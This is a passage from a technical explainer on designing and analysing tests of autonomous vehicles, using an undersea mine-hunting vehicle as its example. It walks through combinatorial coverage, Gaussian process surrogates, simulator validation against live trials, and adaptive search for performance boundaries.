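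Kuhn's explanation based on program branches doesn't apply to neural networks either. He notes that a network's code stays the same and its behavior depends on its training data. The rule is therefore a more reasonable assumption for the undersea vehicle's hand-written software, such as the code that handles a lost link or a low battery, than for its mine-recognition software.

According to the 2004 study, the method may be less effective for software that depends on the order of events, as the software in autonomous vehicles often does. Kuhn's 2016 slides describe a related tool, the *sequence covering array*. In his example, an operator can connect six devices, including a satellite link, a GPS receiver and an unmanned aircraft, in any order. There are 720 possible orders, but ten tests cover every sequence of three devices, possibly with other devices in between. For sequences of two,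 any order and its reverse are enough. Sequence covering arrays account for the order of events but not the time between them, which can matter when one event is a jammed link and the next is a ship passing overhead.

### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

A program may already have years of test results and no budget to start again. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, showed how to count the combinations that such tests contain, whoever designed them. Their four-run example looks like this with the undersea vehicle's conditions:

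| Mission | Sea state | Traffic | False objects | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | None | Few | Off |
| 2 | Calm | Busy | Many | Off |
| 3 | Rough | None | Few | On |
| 4 | Calm | Busy | Many | On |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of settings, which makes 24 combinations. The missions include 19 of them, so coverage is 79%. The missing five are rough water with busy traffic, rough water with many objects, rough water without jamming, no traffic with many objects, and busy traffic with few objects. The team could cover these five with two more missions in rough water. One would have busy traffic, few objects and no jamming, and the other would have no traffic and many objects.

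The same missions score only 33% on a stricter measure, which counts the pairs of factors tested in all four combinations of their settings, because only two of the six pairs meet that standard. Teams therefore need to say which percentage they are quoting. Neither percentage shows whether the vehicle performed well in the conditions it met.

The researchers developed these measures for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written 7,489 tests for one system without using covering arrays. The tests included every combination of values for only 82% of the pairs of variables. A covering array would probably have included every combination for all the pairs in fewer than a hundred tests.

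Measuring coverage also helps a team that cannot run a full array. For 30 two-level factors, Kuhn reports that 33 runs cover all triples and 18 runs cover about 95% of them. The 18-run test leaves about 1,600 of the 32,480 triples untried, but the team can list these and look for dangerous ones.

### Coverage difference between training and use

The same counting can compare the data that trained a machine-learning system with the data it meets in service. If T is the set of combinations in the training data and D is the set in the new data, the *coverage difference* is:

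difference = (number of combinations in D but not in T) / (number of combinations in D)

In 2021, Lanus, Freeman and two NIST researchers tried this on 21,151 satellite images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. Some of the images contained aircraft. They described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of values. Then they trained a model on one region and tested it on the other.

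| Training data | Test data | Pairs in the test data that are missing from training | Result in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | Northern California | 12% | Performance fell |
| Northern California | Southern California | 2% | No fall |

The model trained on about half as many images transferred better. Kuhn, one of the researchers, links this to its more complete set of pairs. The result suggests a check that a navy could make before sending mine-recognition software to a new sea, if it has some sonar images from there.

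One comparison between two regions cannot establish that the missing pairs caused the fall in accuracy. The regions may differ in other ways, and a pair counts as covered whether it appears in one training image or a thousand. Kuhn says much more work is needed to connect coverage difference with accuracy.

### Chance failures and conditions between the levels

An array may contain a combination only once, which is enough to reveal a fault that appears every time. Suppose that busy traffic and jamming together make the vehicle fail in 30% of missions. The six-run array includes that pair once, so it has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Repeating the whole array seven times takes 42 missions and raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 92%. Assigning the factors to different columns each time lets the repeats also test new combinations of three and four conditions. These repeats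 are easy to run in a simulator with realistic random variation. At sea, a team that expects chance failures is usually better off with a designed experiment, which can also measure how often they happen.

A mission that ends early causes a similar problem. If the battery fails before the jamming starts, the mission hasn't tested any of the pairs that include jamming, so the team has to repeat the mission.

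Continuous conditions are difficult because an array needs a short list of levels. Testers usually divide the range into classes within which they expect the system to behave the same way, then test one value from each. Kuhn's 2016 slides include a case that illustrates the risk, although he presents it as a success. Lockheed Martin engineers wanted to know which conditions damaged the F-16's ventral fins, the small fins under its rear fuselage. The combinatorial model listed airspeeds from Mach 0.4 to Mach 1.2 in steps of 0.1, but the damaging combinations included Mach 0.95 and 0.97 with certain rolls and sideslips. An array with only the listed speeds would reveal the problem only if the damage also occurred at Mach 0.9 or 1.0.

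If the designers know where behavior should change, the testers can put levels on both sides of that point. For example, if the undersea vehicle should turn back at 30% charge, they can test it at 29% and 31%. This does not help with unknown thresholds, which are common in software that learned its behavior from data.

### Judging the outcomes and finding the cause

A program can generate ten thousand runs in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the vehicle behaved correctly in each. Checking only for crashes is easy and misses most wrong decisions. A better method is to program the software or simulator with rules that must always hold, such as a minimum distance from the seabed. Kuhn reports that, in tests of smart cards, such rules detected 80% to 90% of the flaws. For a small module, engineers can also build a formal model that calculates the right answer for every run, though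 this takes time and skill.

Another method doesn't require testers to specify the correct output for each test. They run the software with two values from the same class, such as a starting charge of 95% and then 100%, and compare its decisions. If the decisions differ, either the software is wrong or the testers have defined the classes badly. Kuhn tried this on 41 versions of the TCAS module with deliberate errors, and a set of 7,760 tests exposed errors in 22 of them. The method cannot detect an error that leads to the same wrong decision for both values.

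The team then has to find out which conditions caused a failure. Suppose only run 5 of the six-run array fails. Any of the 45 pairs of settings in that run could be the cause. The first step, described in Kuhn's 2023 slides, is to remove every combination that also appears in a run that passed. For run 5, this removes 30 pairs and leaves 15, including busy traffic with jamming.

The team can narrow this down with ten more runs, each repeating run 5 with a single setting changed. If the failure disappears only when the traffic is gone or the jamming is off, that pair is the cause. Both steps assume that the fault appears whenever its conditions are present. If it appears only some of the time, a passing run is weak evidence about the pairs it contained, and the team has to repeat each of the ten runs before ruling anything out.

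## Space-filling designs and surrogate models in simulation

The undersea team needs three days to run six missions at sea, but a simulator might run six thousand overnight. With that many runs, the team can use a space-filling design and a surrogate model to study how the response changes between the extremes of each factor. A design with only two levels per factor cannot show this.

### Why simulators need different designs

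Many simulators are deterministic. If a simulated mission ends with 41.3% of the battery charge left, repeating it will give 41.3% again. Repeated runs at sea measure random variation, but a deterministic simulator has none. In *Space Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation Validation*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Avery, Yi and Miller (2021) therefore call replication "unnecessary and wasteful" for such simulators.

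The usual designs for live tests also put most runs at the extremes, which suits a straight-line response, but a simulated response may bend anywhere. Remaining charge, for example, might hardly change in currents up to 0.8 knots and then fall steeply as the thrusters work harder. Runs at only 0 and 1.5 knots would not show where the fall begins.

Simulators of autonomous vehicles often include random sensor noise, waves or traffic, so they are not deterministic. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, makes such a simulator repeat its results. *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) still treats the outputs as random, because another seed would give another result. The *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery et al., 2019) recommends space-filling designs for exploring a deterministic simulator, a mixture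 of space-filling and classical designs when there is a little randomness, and classical designs with repeated runs when there is a lot, such as when people take part in the simulation.

### Latin hypercube and maximin designs

To build a *Latin hypercube* with five runs, the team divides the range of each factor into five equal intervals and uses every interval exactly once. Here it varies depth from 20 to 80 meters and current from 0 to 1.5 knots, and places each run in the middle of its intervals:

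| Run | Depth | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 m | 0.45 knots |
| 2 | 38 m | 1.35 knots |
| 3 | 50 m | 0.75 knots |
| 4 | 62 m | 0.15 knots |
| 5 | 74 m | 1.05 knots |

Software can produce such a plan by listing the depths in order and shuffling the currents. A third factor adds another, separately shuffled column, so five runs still test five levels of every factor.

An even grid wastes runs when some factors have no effect on the response. A grid of three depths and three currents takes nine runs, but if current has no effect, those runs give only three different results. Avery and colleagues give a larger example, in which a grid of ten factors at three levels each takes 59,049 runs. If only five of the factors affect the response, more than 99% of those runs duplicate others.

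Shuffling can also produce a bad plan. Two of the 120 possible orders of the five currents put all the runs on a diagonal, so that current rises or falls steadily with depth. The team could not then separate the effects of current and depth, just as analysts could not separate those of altitude and range in the Navy's guided rocket test.

A *maximin* design avoids such clustering by making the distance between the two closest runs as large as possible. In the table above, the closest runs are about 2.2 intervals apart, compared with 1.4 on the diagonal, and no other order of the currents increases this distance. Maximin designs that ignore the Latin hypercube rule tend to put too many runs near the edges, and several runs may share a level. Avery and colleagues therefore recommend the Latin hypercube with the largest minimum distance when every factor is continuous and every combination is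 possible.

### Categories and forbidden combinations

An ordinary Latin hypercube cannot include seabed type, because sand and rock have no numerical distance between them. A sliced Latin hypercube contains a smaller Latin hypercube for each category. With five runs on sand and five on rock, each group covers five depth intervals, and the ten runs together cover ten narrower intervals. If seabed type doesn't affect the results, the runs still provide data at ten different depths.

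Forbidden combinations need another method. Suppose the vehicle's software never allows more than 4 knots within 10 meters of the seabed. Deleting the forbidden runs from a finished design would leave the others unevenly spread. A *fast flexible filling* design excludes the region from the start:

1. The program scatters thousands of random points over the permitted region.
2. It groups nearby points into as many clusters as the team can afford runs.
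3. It places one run in each cluster, usually at the center.

Every permitted condition then lies reasonably close to a run. The method can also handle categories, by dividing each cluster's points among them.

### Gaussian process regression

Once the team has its simulated results, it needs to predict the response between the simulated points. *Gaussian process regression*, also called kriging, gives both a prediction and a margin of error, whereas joining the results with straight lines or smooth curves gives only a prediction.

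The method treats the unknown response as a random curve. Before any runs, the value at each setting has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. Values at nearby settings are strongly correlated, and a *covariance function* describes how that correlation weakens with distance. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives a common choice:

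K(r) = τ² e^(−r²/λ)

Here r is the distance between two settings. A larger λ means that the response changes more slowly from one setting to another, so each run is informative about settings farther from it.

Suppose the team expects about 40% remaining charge, with τ = 10 percentage points and λ = 1 (in squared knots). Two simulated missions end with 50% charge at a current of 0.25 knots and 34% at 1.25 knots. The team wants to predict the remaining charge at 0.75 knots, halfway between the two currents.

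The new setting is 0.5 knots from each run, so its correlation with each is e^(−0.25), or 0.779. The two runs are 1 knot apart, so their correlation with each other is e^(−1), or 0.368. Each run then gets a weight of 0.779 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.569. The division allows for the overlap in what the two runs reveal. The predicted mean is:

40 + 0.569 × (50 − 40) + 0.569 × (34 − 40) = 42.3

The predicted variance starts at τ², or 100, and falls according to how closely the new setting correlates with the runs:

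100 × (1 − 0.569 × 0.779 − 0.569 × 0.779) = 11.3

The standard deviation is the square root of that, 3.4 points. The same method gives predictions at other currents:

| Current | Predicted charge | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 knots (simulated) | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 knots | 46.9% | 2.4 | 42.1–51.7% |
| 0.75 knots | 42.3% | 3.4 | 35.7–48.9% |
| 1.25 knots (simulated) | 34% | 0 | 34% |
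| 1.50 knots | 32.4% | 3.1 | 26.4–38.5% |

The uncertainty is zero at the simulated settings and grows with distance from them. A team can also use it to choose the next run, as in adaptive search. With more runs and factors, the calculation uses matrices:

mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = τ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

K is the table of covariances between the runs, k lists the covariances between the new setting and each run, and y lists the results.

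The interval depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1 instead of 1, the prediction at 0.75 knots is almost the same, at 40.3%, but its interval widens to 21–60%. Software normally picks the values of m, τ and λ that make the observed results most probable. This requires many more than two runs. The interval is then usually calculated as if those values were known exactly, so it can be too narrow when there are few runs.

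### Where the method fails

The covariance function above assumes a smooth response, but autonomous software often makes abrupt changes. Suppose the vehicle switches to a more powerful thruster setting when the current reaches 0.8 knots, and always finishes with 50% charge in weaker currents and 34% in stronger ones. Both simulated results would be the same as before, but the true value at 0.75 knots would be 50%, outside the 95% interval. With more runs, the fitted model tends to have either a curve that ripples on both sides of the jump or a small λ, which widens the intervals even where the response is flat.

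With many factors, most new settings are far from any run. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, two random settings are on average about 0.33 apart with one factor and about 1.3 apart with ten. Most predictions are therefore close to m and have wide intervals, unless only a few factors matter.

The number of runs is also limited, because solving the equations exactly takes time proportional to the cube of that number. 10,000 runs need 125 times as much arithmetic as 2,000. Avery and colleagues put the practical limit at about 2,000 runs. Beyond that, they suggest simpler interpolation or separate models for parts of the factor space.

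The basic method fits a curve exactly through every result, so when results are random, chance variation appears as a real effect of the conditions. If two runs with the same settings give different results, the equations have no solution. Analysts can fix both problems by adding a noise variance to each run's diagonal entry in K, which lets the curve pass near the results.

For random outputs, however, Miller recommends a *generalized additive model*, which is easier to fit and interpret. In its simplest form it adds up a separate curve for each factor:

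y = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + e

An engineer can look at the curve for current alone and judge whether it makes sense. The simplest form of the model would miss an interaction like the one between the truck's load and a wet road, so the analyst has to add a term for any pair of factors that may interact.

If a deterministic simulator gives only a pass or a fail, Miller suggests using the nearest run's result as the prediction for an untested point, or fitting a decision tree, which splits the factor space through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both methods can represent a sudden change between pass and fail, but the spacing of the runs limits how precisely they can locate it.

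### An Army test with sudden mode changes

In *Use of Modal Analysis and Surrogate Solution Surfaces*, an Army Research Laboratory note, Debroux (2018) proposed treating a simulated autonomous system as a black box and varying its inputs to find where the output changes steeply. He expected these steep changes to mark changes of mode, such as a drone switching from its route to an evasive maneuver.

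He tested the idea on a function of two variables that forms a rippled surface, with three flat zones added to represent modes. Calculating the surface on a grid of 201 by 201 points took 40,401 evaluations. A program that built a surrogate from unevenly spaced points took 1,099, with a median mean squared error below 0.0001. The surrogate distorted the three zones, but they were still visible, and a map of its slopes showed their edges. A harder version, with a small zone inside a larger one, took 3,609 points.

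The first two numbers make the saving look more impressive than it is. Debroux acknowledged that the full grid may have been finer than necessary, and he did not compare the surrogate with a grid of similar size, such as 33 by 33. The median error can also be low even if errors are large at the edges of the zones, where accuracy mattered most.

Debroux also suggested repeating the calculation during a simulated mission to see whether a learning system is changing its modes as intended. He illustrated this with zones that he resized himself, so the note demonstrates a way to look for mode changes but does not test it on an autonomous system. He expected interdependent inputs to make the edges harder to find.

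### How many simulated runs to make

A common rule of thumb for deterministic simulators is ten runs per factor. Avery and colleagues treat this as a minimum for continuous factors and multiply it by the number of category combinations. Debroux's surrogate needed 1,099 runs for two factors, about 55 times the rule's 20, because of the sharp edges.

The undersea vehicle has four continuous factors (depth, current, speed and charge) and six factors with two categories each, which form 64 combinations. The rule gives a minimum of 10 × 4 × 64, or 2,560 runs, which is above the practical limit for an exact Gaussian process. If the team records sea state as wave height, clutter as the number of false objects and traffic as the number of ships, it has seven numerical factors and eight combinations of categories, and the minimum falls to 560 runs.

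Another way to choose the number of runs is to calculate how evenly designs of different sizes fill the space and pick the size beyond which extra runs bring little improvement. In a two-factor example from Avery and colleagues, that size was 15 to 20 runs. This measure depends only on where the runs are, so it would be the same for a flat response and for one full of sudden drops.

Analysts can check a surrogate directly by comparing its predictions with simulated runs that were not used to build it. In a demonstration Miller describes, analysts simulated the flight of paper airplanes with two continuous factors, launch speed and angle, and three airplane designs. They fitted the surrogates to a sliced Latin hypercube of 300 runs, five times the rule-of-thumb minimum. They used a second set of runs to compare possible models and a third for a final check of the chosen one. The third set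 had to be separate because a model chosen for its score on certain runs will usually score better on those runs than on new ones.

Simulations with random pass/fail results need a different calculation for the number of runs. In *Determining the Necessary Number of Runs in Computer Simulations with Binary Outcomes* (2024), Curtis Miller and Kelly Duffy of the Institute for Defense Analyses found that existing advice was poorly justified, gave no clear answer or did not optimize a statistical measure. For studies of a simulator's overall trends, they argued that analysts should choose the number of runs based on the confidence interval's margin of error.

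For a single success rate p, the standard formula for a margin of error E at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

| Margin of error | Runs if the success rate is 50% | Runs if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

These totals are for estimating one success rate. To estimate a separate rate within 5 percentage points for each of the 64 combinations of categories, the team would need up to 24,640 runs. Fitting one model to all the results usually takes fewer runs, because runs in one category help with the estimates for others.

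Margin of error is in one respect a better guide than power to how many simulation runs to make, because the team has to decide how precise an answer it needs. Power to detect some difference can always be raised by making more runs. With 50,000 runs in each condition, a team would almost certainly detect a fall in success from 90% to 89%, which may make no difference to a mission. *Logistical challenges in modeling marksmanship outcomes* (2024) recommends 5,000 to 10,000 random draws for simulated duels between shooters. If each draw is one duel with a 50% chance of winning, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 draws and 1.0 with 10,000.

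As in live tests, the team can often replace pass/fail scores with continuous measurements, which STAT COE's *Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3* (2014) advises. A simulator can record battery charge or distance from an obstacle at no extra cost.

### Checking the simulator against live tests

None of these margins of error includes the difference between simulated and real performance at sea. To measure that difference, the team needs to run live and simulated missions in matching conditions. It should decide beforehand which responses to compare and how large a difference it can accept.

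Suppose 200 simulated missions in one set of conditions end with an average charge of 40%, while the live missions average 35%. Both sets have a standard deviation of 8 points. A *t-test* divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

T = (40 − 35) / √(8²/200 + 8²/n)

Here n is the number of live missions. The result depends on n even if the averages stay the same:

| Live missions | T | 95% interval for the simulator's error | Conclusion of the t-test |
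|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | −1.7 to 11.7 points | No significant difference |
| 32 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 points | Significant difference |

Accepting every simulator that shows no significant difference from live results would reward programs for doing little live testing. The eight live missions do not show that the simulator is accurate, because it could be overstating the remaining charge by nearly 12 points. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would reduce the standard error only from 2.88 points to 2.83, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the live missions.

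The Department of Defense guidebook on simulation notes that an ordinary test of this kind cannot prove agreement. An *equivalence test* can, because it assumes the difference is too large unless the data rule that out. If the team can accept an error of up to 10 points, the 32 missions are enough to show that the simulator meets this limit at the usual 5% significance level, but the eight are not. With this test, extra live missions help a program with a good enough simulator show that it meets the limit.

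A t-test covers only one set of conditions and compares only averages. To compare live and simulated data across the envelope, analysts can combine them in one regression model and include the data source as a factor. An interaction between source and current would mean that the simulator's error changes with the current. For a single set of conditions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. It can reveal that a simulator gets the average right but produces too few of the very bad missions that would worry a commander.

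Pass/fail results need other methods. In a 2023 paper also listed in the Test Science Research Document Library, Carrington Metts and Curtis Miller developed a test that compares a logistic regression model of live data with one of simulated data. They applied it to torpedo trials and the Navy's Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility, which connects torpedo hardware to a simulated ocean. These methods also make errors, and *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models*, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a way to measure how well they perform.

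The guidebook also recommends a summary score, the *Model Validation Level*, from 0 to 9. It combines how closely the simulator matches the comparison data, how realistic those data are, and how much of the intended range they cover. The first part includes this measure of agreement between averages:

accuracy = e^(−½ × (difference in averages / live standard deviation)²)

For the undersea example, the score is 0.82 whether the team ran 8 live missions or 32, because the formula does not include the number of missions. The score therefore needs a confidence interval or an equivalence test beside it.

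A simulation of an autonomous system usually links several models. For an underwater vehicle, simulated water affects simulated sonar, recognition software interprets the sonar images, and planning software acts on the result. If testers compare only the battery charge left at the end of simulated and live missions, they could miss errors that cancel out, such as sonar that is too clear and a current that is too strong. They therefore need to compare sonar images, detections and route decisions as well as mission results. They can also run the vehicle's software on sonar recordings from live missions to separate errors in the simulated sonar from errors in the software.

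### Why a surrogate reproduces the simulator's errors

A surrogate approximates a simulator, which itself approximates reality, so the surrogate's predictions contain two errors. The team can measure the gap between the surrogate and the simulator with new simulated runs, but it needs live data to find the gap between the simulator and reality.

In the earlier example, the surrogate predicted 42.3% charge at 0.75 knots, with an interval of 35.7–48.9%. That interval is for the simulator's output. If the simulator overstates the charge by 5 percentage points, more simulated runs will narrow the interval around a number that is 5 points too high. If the programmers left out the layer of warm water that bends sound, even a surrogate fitted to ten thousand runs will predict good mine detection in seas where the real sonar cannot reach the bottom.

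Miller points out that a surrogate can still help expose errors in the simulator. If it predicts that the vehicle uses less energy against a stronger current, engineers can look for a mistake before anyone pays for a trial at sea. It can also help them choose which conditions to test in live missions, such as those where the predicted charge is close to zero. Live trials remain necessary because US law does not accept simulation alone as an operational test.

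With enough live missions, the team can fit a second model to the differences between live and simulated results and use it to correct the surrogate. The correction is trustworthy only near the conditions of those missions. If all the missions took place in currents below 0.5 knots, the team has no measurement of the simulator's error at 1.5 knots.

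## Adaptive search for performance boundaries

A surrogate fitted to evenly spread runs blurs an abrupt change, such as the drop in the undersea vehicle's remaining charge when it switches thruster settings at 0.8 knots. With adaptive search, the team can use earlier results to place more runs near the drop.

### Boundaries, failures and worst cases

A performance boundary is a place in the factor space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. Mullins's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), defines boundaries more precisely by first sorting results into *performance modes*, or distinct kinds of outcome. A vehicle that has to visit a waypoint and then return to a recovery point has four modes, because it may reach both, only the waypoint, only the recovery point, or neither. A boundary separates two modes,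 so four modes allow six kinds of boundary.

A failure is the result of one run, and it may occur far from any boundary. If the vehicle starts with 5% charge, it will fail in almost any conditions, so changing the current slightly will make no difference. A boundary can also separate two successes, such as missions that end with 50% and 34% charge.

The worst case combines the strongest current, the roughest sea and the lowest charge. If the vehicle fails there, the team still doesn't know how much easier the conditions must be for it to succeed. Mullins adds that worst-case tests can miss failures and boundaries that occur in more moderate conditions.

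The edge of the operational envelope depends on the mission, but performance boundaries depend on how the vehicle behaves and may run through the middle of the envelope. Ideally, no boundary between success and failure would lie inside the envelope.

### Why test near a boundary

Suppose a team is 99% sure that the vehicle will return from a mission in calm, shallow water. One more such mission will probably confirm what the team already believes. Information theory measures the average information in a pass/fail result, in bits, as:

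H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the team's estimate, before the run, of the probability of success. H is 0.08 bits when p is 0.99 and 1 bit, about twelve times as much, when p is 0.5. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) applies similar reasoning to live trials, arguing that field tests cost too much to use on conditions in which the vehicle's performance is already certain.

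The savings from adaptive search are easiest to see with a single factor. Suppose the vehicle completes its mission in still water and fails in a current of 1.5 knots, and the true limit is 0.9 knots. If the team spaces seven simulated runs evenly across that range, it learns only that the limit is between 0.75 and 0.94 knots. If it starts at the midpoint and keeps halving the interval that contains the change, seven runs place the limit between 0.891 and 0.902 knots.

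Suppose a software fault also makes the vehicle fail in currents of 0.3 to 0.4 knots. The halving search misses the fault because it never tests a current below 0.75 knots, but the evenly spaced run at 0.375 knots finds it. A search therefore has to divide its runs between refining the boundaries it has found and exploring conditions it hasn't tried. With more factors, there is no single interval to halve, because the boundary is a curve with two factors and a nine-dimensional surface with ten.

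The argument for testing near boundaries also depends on why the team is 99% sure. If it has already flown a hundred live missions, another would add little. But if the team has only simulator results, a live mission in easy conditions also tests the simulator, and a failure there would be more alarming than one near a known boundary.

### How RAPT chooses its runs

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) with Defense Department funding to help test ranges choose a few live trials from a very large number of possible ones. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. RAPT runs the vehicle's decision-making software in a simulator as a black box, so testers do not need access to the code.

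Testers first list the environmental, mission and vehicle factors and the range of each. They also choose scores that an outside observer could measure, such as distance from a waypoint or fuel used. RAPT accepts several separate scores and looks for combinations of factor values where they change. Many other search methods need a single formula to score the whole mission, so an engineer has to decide, for example, how many abandoned surveys are as bad as one collision.

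It simulates a first batch of random scenarios and fits a Gaussian process to the results. RAPT then generates many random candidates, grades them, simulates those with the highest grades, and fits the model again. It repeats this until it has used up its runs. In Mullins's dissertation, the grade for a candidate x is:

M(x) = |∇μ(x)|ᵍ × σ(x)ᵛ

The first term, |∇μ(x)|, is the steepness of the predicted response at x, and σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction. Increasing the exponent g puts more runs where the predicted response is steep, and increasing the exponent v puts more runs far from earlier ones.

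The Gaussian process fitted earlier to two simulated missions, at 0.25 and 1.25 knots, can show how this works. With g and v both set to 1, the grades are:

| Current | Predicted slope (points of charge per knot) | Standard deviation (points) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 knots (simulated) | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 knots | 16.2 | 2.4 | 39 |
| 0.75 knots | 19.7 | 3.4 | 66 |
| 1.50 knots | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7 |

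Of these four settings, 0.75 knots has the highest grade, so the next run uses it. The prediction at 1.5 knots is almost as uncertain, but the predicted curve is nearly flat there, so its grade is low. If the real drop is at 0.8 knots, the run at 0.75 will end with 50% charge instead of the predicted 42%. The refitted curve will then be steepest between 0.75 and 1.25 knots, and the search will concentrate there.

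### A faster search for more factors

Refitting a Gaussian process after every batch becomes slow as runs accumulate. For a fixed batch size, the total computation grows with the fourth power of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies it by 16. Mullins therefore developed a second search that scores each candidate using its nearest simulated neighbors. The score is the variation among the neighbors' results multiplied by their average distance from the candidate, again with an exponent on each term. With this search, doubling the runs multiplies the total computation by only a little more than four.

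When outcomes are categories, the program measures variation as the share of neighbor pairs whose outcomes differ. If three of a candidate's five neighbors succeeded and two failed, six of the ten pairs differ, so the variation is 0.6.

This search depends on distances between runs, and factors that have no effect distort those distances. Two scenarios may differ only in the position of an obstacle that the vehicle never meets, yet the search will measure them as far apart. Mullins fits a decision tree to the results to estimate how much each factor matters, then shrinks the scale of the unimportant ones. He tested this by adding up to ten irrelevant factors to an artificial function with three real ones. The share of runs close to a boundary fell by about 90% without scaling and by about 15% with it.

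Scaling is also risky because a factor that matters only in a small part of the factor space can appear unimportant overall. The program will then shrink that factor everywhere and may treat scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary as near duplicates.

### From simulated runs to boundary pairs

After the search, RAPT sorts the runs into performance modes. If every score is pass or fail, each combination of scores is a mode. For continuous scores, it uses *mean-shift clustering*, which repeatedly moves each result to the average of the results around it until they gather at a few points. Charges near 50% and near 34% would gather at two points, forming two modes. Testers must choose how wide a neighborhood the program averages over, but they don't have to specify the number of modes.

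RAPT then uses DBSCAN to divide each mode into separate regions of the factor space. DBSCAN starts with a run that has at least a chosen number of neighbors within a chosen distance, groups it with those neighbors, and continues outward from them. This can separate failures in strong currents from failures over a cluttered seabed, even if their scores are identical.

For each run, the program looks for the nearest run in a different mode. If the two are close enough, they form a *boundary pair*. An engineer can compare the two scenarios to look for the difference that changed the outcome. APL's patent on the method, *Determining performance of autonomy decision-making engines*, also describes ranking scenarios by their distance from a boundary, so engineers can use the highest-ranked ones to correct the software or plan field tests.

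For live tests, Mullins recommends pairs of missions that fall on opposite sides of the boundary but are not too close together. In simulation, a team can set the current to 0.89 knots in one run and 0.90 in the next, but no crew can do that at sea. If the real current is slightly stronger than planned, both missions may fall on the same side of the boundary.

### Results on artificial functions

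Nobody knows beforehand where a real vehicle's boundaries are, so the 2017 article tests RAPT on three mathematical functions with known boundaries. *Custom2d* has two inputs and a continuous output with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. *Plates2d* divides a two-input space into flat regions with sharp edges, and *Plates3d* does the same with three inputs.

Mullins and colleagues compared the Gaussian process search with a Latin hypercube. They report that the search did better on every measure and covered nearly all of the Plates2d boundary with fewer than half as many runs. They also name Metropolis sampling, a random walk that spends more time where a chosen function is high, as a baseline, but give no figures for it.

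The article's table of results covers only the step that identifies boundaries after the runs are complete. To test this step separately from the search, the researchers gave it Latin hypercube samples, with 5,000 runs for each two-input function and 15,000 for Plates3d. *Precision* is the share of runs labeled as close to a boundary that were close to one. *Recall* is the share of runs close to a boundary that the program labeled correctly.

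| Function | Steepest-slope method: precision | Steepest-slope method: recall | Mean shift: precision | Mean shift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2d | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Plates2d | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Plates3d | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

The steepest-slope method keeps the 10% of runs where the response is steepest and groups them with DBSCAN. On Plates2d it missed two thirds of the runs close to a boundary. Because it always keeps the steepest 10%, it could also report boundaries in a function that has none. On Custom2d, about half of the runs that mean shift labeled were not close to a boundary.

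The article concludes that both methods can achieve high precision and recall, but the table supports this for only two of the six combinations of method and function: mean shift on Plates2d and the steepest-slope method on Plates3d. The article also says mean shift has better recall when the output is a category, but on Plates3d its recall was almost 29 percentage points lower than the steepest-slope method's. Either method is likely to report some false boundaries or miss some real ones, depending on the shape of the response.

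Mullins's dissertation compares the searches themselves. Its figures for the two functions with two inputs are almost identical, which may be a copying error, so the Plates3d results are safer to rely on. In the table below, a Sobol design is a standard space-filling sequence, and LOLA-Voronoi is an existing adaptive method designed to make a surrogate accurate everywhere.

| Method | Share of 3,000 runs close to a boundary | Runs needed to cover 90% of the boundaries | Computing time for 3,000 runs |
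|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol design | 3.5% | 26,200 | 0.2 seconds |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 4.2% | No figure | 246 seconds |
| Gaussian process search | 7.4% | 21,300 | 33 seconds |
| Nearest-neighbor search | 12.2% | 12,100 | 2 seconds |

The nearest-neighbor search needed fewer than half as many runs as the Sobol design, while the Gaussian process search needed only about 19% fewer. Even the best method placed only 12% of its first 3,000 runs close to a boundary, although the problem had only three inputs.

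These functions also suit the method. The researchers designed them to contain many boundaries, so a first random batch would almost certainly find some. A mature vehicle might fail in only one small region of the factor space, and the first batch would then give the search much less information.

### From six factors to eighteen

The 2017 article also describes a simulated underwater vehicle that must cross a two-kilometer area, reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 meters wide, can move east-west and north-south, which gives six factors. The vehicle estimates the distance left in its mission and turns back if it does not have enough charge. The researchers kept its decision-making simple so that the search would have performance boundaries to find. The article does not report the search results for this case.

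Mullins gives results for a harder mission with 18 factors, including the start time, the positions of five obstacles and a period in which the vehicle must surface and transmit data. He submitted a million scenarios chosen by a Sobol design and another million by the scaled nearest-neighbor search. About 850,000 of the Sobol scenarios and about 883,000 of the search scenarios gave valid results.

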